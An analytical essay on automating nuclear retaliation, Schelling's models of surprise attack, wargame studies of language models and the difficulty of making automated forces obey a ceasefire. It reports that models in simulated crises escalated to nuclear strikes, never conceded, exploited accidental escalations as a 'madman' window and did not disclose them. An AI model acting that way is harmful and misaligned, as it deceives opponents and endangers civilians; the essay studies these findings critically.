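The MPs thought a nuclear attack equally likely in both versions but were more reluctant to risk one from a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a new technology that nobody can reason with, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for yielding to it. The experiment didn't test either explanation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider readership, they write that automation made the threats more credible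 and respondents more willing to back down. That simplifies the results, since the MPs didn't find the automated threat more credible.

The researchers had also expected automation to harm Russia in the long run by making the public feel more threatened and more willing to pay for defence. They found no significant such effect in the public samples, perhaps because any nuclear threat alarmed people, whether or not it was automated.

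A survey can't show what ministers would do with their own cities at risk. Respondents also knew that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to guess, and only one side in the scenario had a machine. The experiments are therefore better evidence that governments would be tempted to automate their threats than that automated threats would work. In the first sample, 42 to 47 percent of respondents still favoured crossing Putin's line. If their government had crossed it, an ordinary bluff would have failed without a nuclear explosion, but a working machine would have launched nuclear weapons.

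Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such machines to anyone. They want governments to prepare for an adversary who might build one.

### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American system, Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), has a defensive aim. They argue that new weapons leave the president too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Intercontinental missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can manoeuvre and flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. The United States has to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order before the attack destroys its means of doing so. An enemy who thinks the United States can't do this in time may be tempted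 to strike.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before responding. It could attack first when intelligence indicated that an enemy was preparing to strike, a policy they consider contrary to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals so that they had equally little time to respond, in the hope that they would negotiate.

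Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack and order the response the president had chosen in advance for that kind of attack. This would go further than Perimeter, because the software would assess an incoming attack and select the reply while the leaders might still be alive. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI fails often and that a program can't practise nuclear war as it can practise the board game Go. They renewed the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

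Short warning times are a real problem, but the best reply is probably the first alternative on their own list, which is to ensure that enough weapons survive an attack that nobody has to decide within six minutes. In November 1979, a six-minute limit would have run out before NORAD's staff had ruled out an attack. A president can decide in advance how to respond to certain categories of attack, but Schelling doubted that any government has a firm plan for every important contingency, even the foreseeable ones. Software would still have to fit an unforeseen attack into one of the president's categories.

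Schwartz and Horowitz list further objections. Automated systems also fail outside laboratories, as when flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning system can be harder to inspect than a set of fixed rules like Perimeter's. A hacker might also disable the system so that the country couldn't retaliate, which is a particular problem for a dead hand because it is meant to make retaliation certain.

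AI could still help without the power to launch nuclear weapons, for instance by finding weaknesses in the communication network. Lowther and McGiffin themselves think it is best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose among planned responses.

### The fear of being struck first

An automated threat is also dangerous because it changes what the other side expects. Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, so either may fire in self-defence.

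Suppose that A loses nothing if there is peace, 70 if it strikes first and 100 if B strikes first. If A puts the probability of an attack by B at p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p. Its loss from striking first is 70 whatever B was planning, so striking first is better only if p is above 70 percent. If A has weapons that could destroy most of B's missiles on the ground, its loss from striking first might be only 30, and the threshold would fall to 30 percent. B can do the same calculation and will see that A now needs much less provocation to strike.

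In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players' fears of each other could build until one attacked. In the version in his book, these fears either add nothing to the original risk or lead straight to war. Suppose both governments' thresholds for striking first are 70 percent, and both know that each has a 10 percent chance of attacking through madness or malfunction. Neither chance justifies a first strike, and each side can see this, so it has nothing to fear beyond the original 10 percent. If A's chance were 75 percent, B would strike, and A, knowing this, would try to strike sooner.

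Imperfect warning systems on both sides produce a gradual spiral. A nervous government sets its system to require less evidence of an attack, which makes the system more likely to mistake a flock of seagulls for an attack and retaliate. The other side then has more to fear and makes its own system more sensitive. Suppose each side has a 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis, plus half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 2 percent. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 percent, and if each adds all of it, they keep rising. In Schelling's model, the chances settle if the product of the two sides' responses is below 1, the same condition that keeps strikes from growing when A and B answer each other's attacks.

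A dead hand affects this calculation in opposite ways. If A knows that B will retaliate even after losing its leaders, A might lose 95 instead of 70 by striking first, which raises its threshold for doing so to 95 percent. But A also has to allow for the chance that B's machine will fire by mistake, which raises A's estimate of p. The machine makes both sides safer only if it works reliably and A believes it does.

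The threshold leaves out several reasons to hold back, most importantly that a first strike may gain almost nothing. According to Podvig, one Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack but thought these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Against such an enemy, a government's losses might be 98 if it struck first and 100 if it was struck first, so it would have to be 98 percent sure of an attack before a first strike made sense. Schelling concluded that protecting each side's weapons does more to prevent a surprise attack than counting them.

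The calculation also treats the choice as now or never, although A could wait and check the warning. What A does while it waits also affects p, since B may become less afraid if A keeps its bombers on the ground. An attack isn't always the start of a full-scale war. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have answered a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

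Leaders in real crises have also held back for reasons that had little to do with thresholds. Many scholars believe that a taboo against using nuclear weapons restrains governments even when the victim couldn't retaliate. Programmers could include such reasons in A's system by giving them a numerical weight against nuclear use. In the calculation above, the 70 and the 100 include only A's own losses, so the deaths of B's citizens don't affect the result.

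## What AI models have done when they command both sides

Large language models learn from human writing, which contains many reasons not to use nuclear weapons, so a programmer wouldn't have to turn those reasons into numbers. To see whether the models act on those reasons, researchers have had them play national leaders in imaginary crises, sometimes on both sides. Most of the models were ordinary commercial products.

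Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the university, notes in a policy brief on the study that a 2021 study had already linked heavy automation in wargames with nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

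### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes Project Kahn, the most detailed experiment of this kind. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two imaginary nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta has the larger army.

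On each turn, each model writes an assessment of the crisis and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then announces a move (the *signal*) and chooses the move it will actually make (the *action*), which can be different. Both sides decide at the same time and see each other's signal and action only afterwards.

The models choose from 30 options, which they see described in words without numbers. For his analysis, Payne numbers the options from −95, complete surrender, to 1000, a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The nuclear options begin at 125, at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450, it hits a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon, and at 725 it carries out several such strikes. The options at 850 and 950 are threats against cities.

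After each turn, the side that chose the higher option gains "territory" in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points wins the game at once. In one game between two copies of Claude, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 but had won by turn 7, after it threatened its opponent's cities while the opponent chose a lesser threat. A nuclear strike can also win the game before the other side can retaliate. Under the rules, mutual destruction occurs only if both sides launch an all-out attack in the same turn.

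When a model chooses a nuclear option, the program sometimes inserts an accident that raises the choice by one to three rungs. The probability is 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how high the model has rated the risk of miscalculation. The program tells only that model that the increase was accidental.

The table shows how often each model reached the main thresholds. Each made 14 appearances, counting both copies when it played itself.

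| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical threshold (450 or above) | Threat against cities (850 or above) | All-out nuclear attack (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident |

Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. When the stakes were low, 84 percent of its actions below 200 matched its signals. Between 200 and 500, 70 percent went further than it had announced. Gemini matched its signals only half the time and described its own unpredictability as a tool. The role may partly explain this, since Payne's instructions describe Beta's leader as unpredictable and dramatic. But Payne points out that every model played both leaders and behaved much the same in either role.

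None of the models made a concession. Eight of the options on their list were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and a player choosing at random would have picked one about 175 times in 658 choices. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that models in many games refused to back down, since returning to those positions is a kind of retreat. Payne's scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, allies would defect if the leader appeared weak, and in another, defeat meant the leadership would be imprisoned or executed.

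Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from announcements upward, that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. They de-escalated after 18 percent of actions at or above the tactical threshold, although a table in his appendix gives 14 percent, or 4 of 28. He gives no comparable figure for conventional moves, so it is unclear whether nuclear moves were less effective. These figures also don't measure successful deterrence, because an attack that a threat prevented would not appear in them.

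Payne concludes that the models used nuclear weapons more for compellence than for deterrence, because the weapons won them territory. But the weapons rarely made opponents back down, which is what compellence usually means.

In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game reached 575, a nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland. Each result comes from a single game, but they suggest that A's engineers could test their border system against a copy of itself, see little escalation, and learn little about how an exchange with B's system would go.

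### The effect of a deadline

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The other nine could last up to 40 turns. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model, but its average action includes them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
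|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

With a deadline, the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly moved, while GPT-5.2's more than doubled. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested its resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

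The prisoner's dilemma offers a simpler explanation of GPT-5.2's behavior than Payne's comparison to Jekyll and Hyde. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so a player who knows which round is the last has much less reason to hold back. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Wars don't normally have a known last turn, but the deadline in an ultimatum might have a similar effect.

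The scenarios with deadlines were often also more desperate, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the rest of the scenario. In one, both leaders were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne's appendix mentions games in which this scenario had no enforced deadline and GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. Those games would be the best available test of the deadline alone, but he gives no figures for them, and his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

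### All-out war by accident

Three all-out nuclear attacks occurred in the tournament. Gemini chose one deliberately on turn 4 of the scenario just described, writing that the window for pre-emptive action was closing. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and the accident rule raised it to an all-out attack.

In one of them, GPT-5.2 was losing territory to Gemini on turn 19 of 20 when it announced and chose option 725. Its written reasons described several low-yield strikes, "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed area, that would avoid population centres. The program then applied a random accident that raised the choice by three rungs, from several battlefield strikes to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini had no information to distinguish the accident from a decision to destroy its cities. It had forecast an all-out conventional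 effort and was "annihilated", in Payne's word, and the game ended.

A government that issued that order would have destroyed a capital when it intended a nuclear campaign in one region. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen to use nuclear weapons, so the accident explains only the last three rungs of escalation.

Payne says in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose the all-out attack (1000) in these games. In his main text and other footnotes, he says it chose 725 in one and 950 in the other. Those choices fit the accident rule, since 1000 is three rungs above 725 and one above 950. At 950, any accident leads to all-out war, so each use of this "final warning" carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of one. Even as a threat, choosing 950 was the kind of gamble that Schelling described, whether or not the model had information about the odds.

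Payne also reports that 86 percent of games had an accident, meaning that the program raised a model's choice at least once. This happened 46 times across 18 games. The percentage doesn't measure how often the models made mistakes.

Payne's program prompted the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation had been accidental, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote that one of its own accidents had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably.

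The models on the receiving end treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Assuming intent may still have been reasonable, because accidents affected at most about 15 percent of nuclear choices, while Claude's actions above 200 went beyond its signals in well over half of cases. A model that always assumed intent would usually have been right, but it would have misread the accidents, where a correction could have stopped the escalation.

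### What the 95 percent counts

Most coverage of Payne's study led with the figure of 95 percent, which Payne gives for both nuclear signalling and nuclear use. Both sides signalled in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95 percent. Axios and Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* correctly reported the figure for use, while a King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the figure for signalling.

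Both figures correspond to 20 of 21 games. If the two sides are counted separately, a side reached nuclear signalling in 41 of 42 appearances and the tactical threshold in 32, or 76 percent. This is why Payne also writes that nuclear use was less common than signalling.

The figure for nuclear use may be too high because it includes every choice at 450 or above, and the options at 850 and 950 are worded as threats. When Claude chose 850 in one game, it wrote that this would keep it "below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions on which a state threatened strategic attack without the full territorial effect. Under his rules, this means that nobody had yet used a tactical weapon. If these occasions were in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81 percent.

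Even a correct count of games with a strike wouldn't reveal much, because the two sides make about 31 choices per game on average and a single strike is enough for a game to count. Six of the 30 options are at or above the tactical threshold, so two players choosing at random would have a 99.9 percent chance of reaching it at least once in 31 choices. The absence of concessions is much stronger evidence of a tendency in the models, since random choice would have produced many.

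Public accounts changed the meaning of another figure, the 25 percent rate of de-escalation. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay for general readers, applied it to tactical nuclear use, and Axios applied it to cases where an enemy had used nuclear weapons. In the study, the rate covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements. The rate for the tactical threshold is 18 percent.

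*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public came away believing the opposite of what had happened. It points out that in over 95 percent of games the models did not choose to launch nuclear attacks on population centres, even though the rules rewarded aggression. That figure covers only deliberate all-out attacks, of which there was one in 21 games. It offers little reassurance to the leaders of A and B, who would consider even a single tactical strike a catastrophe.

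### Games with other rules

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, came closer to the situation of A and B. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first test, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third test, Red had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

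League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, the third test changed the goal while leaving the players free to invent their moves, so the goal is the most likely explanation. They add that their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways, the free-form moves and the absence of set goals, and that they don't know which kept the first versions peaceful.

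*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes less extreme results. Keay gave a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and had it weigh escalation against restraint in specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was at stake. Their use was usually limited, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage.

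Keay gives no figures for how often any of this happened. He reports reaching similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but he had also given the model lessons from such exercises, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The pattern does match the danger that a collapsing front could trigger nuclear threats between A and B.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested single decisions on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.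 Almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

Part of the gap between 1.9 percent and Payne's 95 percent comes from counting decisions in the first study and whole games in Payne's. If each of the 31 choices in a typical game carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, 45 percent of games would include it. To reach 95 percent, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per choice. Payne's models did escalate more, but by something like a factor of five rather than the factor of fifty between the two percentages. This comparison is rough because choices within a game aren't really independent.

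Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation cases, even though only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models also chose them more often when the scenario added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. If such a model recommended restraint in one test, A's engineers couldn't count on the same answer the next time.

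*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) examined whether the language of the question affects the advice a model gives. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Touchent had written the previous nine rounds in advance. The instructions told the model that its leadership expected it to win. Only its own country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would eliminate the opponent and win the game with no possibility of retaliation. The table gives the share of runs in which three of the models launched.

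| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Even: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

When Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Its reasons in Japanese often mentioned civilians or the moral consequences, though the instructions mentioned neither. In a follow-up test, Touchent gave Sonnet English instructions, and it launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English. The 93 percent figure is a reason for caution about these results, because Sonnet would presumably have reasoned in English anyway, yet telling it to do so raised the launch rate from 40 percent.

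The victim can't retaliate, so the study measures whether a model holds back when only its own values would restrain it. It can't show how a model would behave in an exchange like the one between A and B.

In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in at least 93 percent of runs in every situation and language, even when it was about to win without them. This differs from how OpenAI's models behaved in Payne's research. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against many other strategies and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne's summary, OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously among hostile opponents, Gemini exploited cooperative players and punished those who attacked, and Claude adapted flexibly. Payne sees the same tendencies in his nuclear games, where GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model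 when there was no deadline.

### Model, goal, menu or deadline

The choice of model matters. Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules and instructions, and Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models in the escalation scenarios. But GPT-5.2 was the most cautious model in one game and among the most aggressive in another, so probably no model is safest in every situation.

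Payne suspects that training explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, which may teach it to avoid aggressive language and actions until the pressure becomes strong enough. He acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this, because OpenAI hasn't published the training details.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the source of the escalation in the texts used to train the models. Strategists, including Schelling, Kahn and Jervis, have written a great deal about threats and resolve, but the field has produced much less about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on appearing willing, and express their doubts in private meetings that the training texts don't cover.

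Touchent's experiment offers some support for this, since a model reasoning in Japanese may draw on texts that describe Hiroshima from the victims' side. League and Dawson also noticed signs that models were repeating their training data. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of earlier events in the game. But training data can't be the whole explanation. Models trained on broadly similar material found peaceful ways out of the dispute between Red and Blue, and GPT-5.2 had the same training data whether or not it faced a deadline.

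The goal seems to be the most important cause, though the evidence is thin. In League and Dawson's game, nuclear use appeared when one side had to win the dispute. Touchent instructed the models to win. Payne says his code never stated an objective, but his scenarios described defeat as ruinous and his scoring awarded ground to whichever side escalated further. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation gained ground even if nobody explained it. The deadline may also have mattered largely because of the goal, since it made winning later impossible.

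There is almost no evidence on how giving models a list of moves affects what they choose. A list that includes tactical nuclear strikes presents them as normal moves, while a model that has to describe its own move may never propose one. But Payne's list also included eight concessions, and no model chose any of them. Nobody has run the same crisis with and without a list while keeping everything else fixed.

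League and Dawson propose such an experiment. They would use one version of one model in one scenario and vary only whether the model picks from a list and whether it receives a goal. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough, which would cost little compared with any wargame with human players. Running each condition with and without a deadline would double the number of conditions and also test Payne's most striking result.

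Panda and Reddie think that games between models show how models behave, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to predict human leaders' choices from Payne's tournament. The objection is weaker for A and B, where the software's behaviour is what matters, although their systems needn't be language models. None of the games tested whether a model would stop fighting when its own government ordered it to, and all of them gave the software as long as it needed for each move.

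If the goal is the main cause, replacing A's simple program with a language model would solve less than it seems to. The model might recognise a warning shot or a pause that the old program would have missed, but it would still have instructions to answer every attack. League and Dawson's Red had twice found a way out, but stopped finding one once it was told to prevail.

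## Why a ceasefire between people may not stop the machines

At 4 a.m., after a night of strikes, the prime ministers of A and B speak by telephone and sincerely agree that the fighting will stop at 6. Their agreement still has to become a *stand-down order*, the command for their forces to stop. The order has to reach every command post and weapon, and each has to verify that it is genuine and carry it out. Weapons already in flight have to turn back. If something explodes at 6:04, somebody has to judge whether it breaks the ceasefire, and perhaps decide not to retaliate even if it does.

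Human armies have failed at most of these steps. An automated force would avoid some of their failures, such as a soldier attacking for revenge, but it could fail in ways that are harder to notice.

### What exactly has to stop

The two sides may agree on less than they think. When the United States and Iran announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April 2026, Israel declared that it didn't cover the war against Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon, and stepped up its bombing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Pakistan, which had helped broker the deal, had originally said the deal included Lebanon. Iran kept up its blockade of oil tankers in protest.

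Officers who don't understand a ceasefire can ask what it means, but a program can't follow one unless someone puts the terms into its settings. If A's engineers leave the jamming of B's radars switched on because nobody mentioned it, B's system may classify the jamming as preparation for an attack.

A worse problem is that the standing instruction may let the strikes continue. A's government won't want to leave the border undefended, so it will probably order its system to stop attacking while still answering attacks. But the system has only been answering attacks all night, so if it classifies its own strikes as defence, the order changes nothing. To end the exchange, the order has to forbid replies too, at least for a while, and a nervous government may not dare to do that.

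Other settings can stay in place after the fighting stops. If A's programmers raised the probability that an unknown aircraft is hostile, perhaps after an intelligence report, the system will keep using the wartime figure until someone lowers it.

The two hours before the deadline are also dangerous. German and Allied delegates signed the armistice of 1918 shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November, to take effect at 11. Some commanders kept attacking although they knew the war was about to end, and artillery fired until the last minutes. The historian Joseph Persico estimates that about 2,700 men died that day. Those commanders broke no rule, because the armistice allowed fighting until 11.

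A planning program might do the same for a different reason. If its goal is to hold as much ground as possible at 6, and B can't punish it afterwards, it should save its largest strike for just before the deadline. GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in Payne's nuclear games when it had a deadline. B's reply to a strike at 5:55 would also arrive after 6, so A's system would record it as a violation.

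### Getting the order through

British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, a British army attacked New Orleans and suffered about 2,000 casualties. The treaty stopped hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, which the United States did in February, so the war was still under way, although people often describe the battle as fought after it had ended. The negotiators allowed for slow news by requiring each side to return only ships captured after a grace period, which ran from 12 days off the American coast to 120 days in the most distant seas.

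An order to stop sent by radio can fail to arrive. A drone's receiver may be damaged, or a hill may block the signal. A's jammers could also prevent B's drones from receiving B's order, so the prime ministers would have to end the jamming before the strikes.

A force that can fight without its commanders is also harder to stop. Small Wars Journal describes Iran's "mosaic defence", in which semi-autonomous regional units can operate without higher command. This structure helped Iran keep fighting after strikes aimed at its leaders. In the hours after the April 2026 ceasefire began, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia reported more Iranian launches, according to Washington Examiner's *How Iran has changed from the start of the war until the ceasefire*. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said Iran's decentralised structure made field commanders hard to reach,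 according to Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire*.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* reports that Hegseth also took the launches as a sign that the war had damaged Iran's command system. He had an interest in that explanation, and Iran may have ordered some of the launches. But if he was right, the American campaign had made the ceasefire harder to carry out, since by the Pentagon's count it had hit more than 2,000 command-and-control sites. A's system would create the same problem if it treated B's radio masts as targets. Each mast it destroyed would weaken B's attacks that night, but would also leave more of B's drones unable to receive a ceasefire order in the morning.

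Germany's submarines show how hard it can be to find out why attacks continued after an order to stop. On 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered them to stop attacking from the next morning. U-853 sank a coal ship off Rhode Island on the afternoon of 5 May, and U-2336 sank two freighters off Scotland on 7 May. The captain of U-2336 said he hadn't received the order, which is plausible because a submerged submarine can easily miss a radio message. Nobody could ask U-853's crew whether they had received it, because American ships destroyed the submarine the day after its attack and killed everyone on board.

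The recipient of an order can also doubt that it is real. On 30 June 1815, the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a ship of the British East India Company, in the strait between Java and Sumatra. The British captain announced that the war had ended. The American captain suspected a trick, demanded that the *Nautilus* lower its flag, and opened fire when it didn't, killing several of its crew. Even the longest grace period in the peace treaty had expired almost two weeks earlier.

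An enemy could use a forged stand-down order to stop A's drones from fighting, so A's designers have good reason to make the drones require a secret code. But the stricter the check, the more often it will reject a genuine order, for instance because the code changed at midnight while some drones were out of contact. Soldiers who doubt an order can look for other evidence, such as whether the other side has stopped firing, whereas a drone can do this only if somebody has designed it to.

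A's designers also have to decide what a drone should do if it loses contact with its commanders. A *fail-safe* system stops, and a *fail-deadly* system attacks. Fail-safe drones would solve the problem of missed orders, but B could then disable A's whole force by jamming it. The designers may therefore let each drone carry on with its last instruction, which at 6 a.m. would still be to attack. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, was closer to fail-deadly, because losing contact with the leadership was one of its conditions for a launch.

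### One weapon in a thousand

If each of N weapons has a probability p of missing the order, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each weapon independently has a 0.1 percent chance of missing the ceasefire order, the chance that at least one weapon in a group of 1,000 misses it is 63 percent. A and B have 1,000 weapons each, so the chance that at least one weapon on either side misses the order is 86 percent.

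| Chance that a given weapon misses the order | At least one of A's 1,000 misses it | At least one of both sides' 2,000 misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2% |

A weapon that misses the order might be in a shed or find no target, so it won't necessarily attack. If only one in ten of these weapons attacks, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the results in the third row instead of the second, and the chance of a violation by either side falls to 18 percent.

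Failures may also come in groups. If A's drones receive the ceasefire order through ten relay stations, each serving 100 drones and each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance that any drone misses the order is about 1 percent. But if a station does fail, all 100 of its drones miss the order, and B would find it hard to believe that a strike by 100 drones was an accident.

If B's system still has orders to answer attacks, it will respond after one stray drone hits B. At a multiplier of 1.2 it should send 1.2 drones, so what happens next depends on rounding. If both systems round to the nearest whole drone, they will trade single drones indefinitely. If they round up, the 15th reply will be 48 drones and will come two and a half hours after the first.

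A's government may also believe that B broke the ceasefire. The stray drone was out of contact, so A's command post has no record of its attack, and the post's log for that morning begins with B's retaliation.

If every missed order led to a strike, A and B would need more than seven ceasefires on average before one passed without a violation, although each failure would use up some of the weapons that could cause the next failure.

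### Weapons already on their way

On 24 June 2025, Israel and Iran agreed to stop fighting after 12 days of war. Israel said that Iran then launched three missiles, one at 7:06 a.m. and two at 10:25, which did no damage. Israel's defence minister ordered retaliation, and fighter jets were already flying towards Iran when Donald Trump asked the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to call off the attack. Netanyahu replied that he couldn't cancel it completely. Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran* (2025) reports that Israel cancelled strikes on a large number of targets and hit one radar system outside Tehran. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that several aircraft already on the way to their targets received orders to return.

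Trump simplified this when he told reporters that day that Israel "turned back" and didn't carry out the raid (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks on the Situation in Israel and Iran*, 2025). Israel had carried out a small part of it. Still, the recall worked on aircraft already in flight, because the pilots were in radio contact, the flight to Iran was long enough for two heads of government to talk, and the pilots could understand a change of orders halfway.

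A's drones reach their targets in less than nine minutes. An officer at the command post might recall some of them in that time, but two prime ministers could hardly finish a telephone call. Some weapons can't be recalled at all. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) counts among these missiles and submarines with AI built into their hardware, since nobody can correct their errors during a mission.

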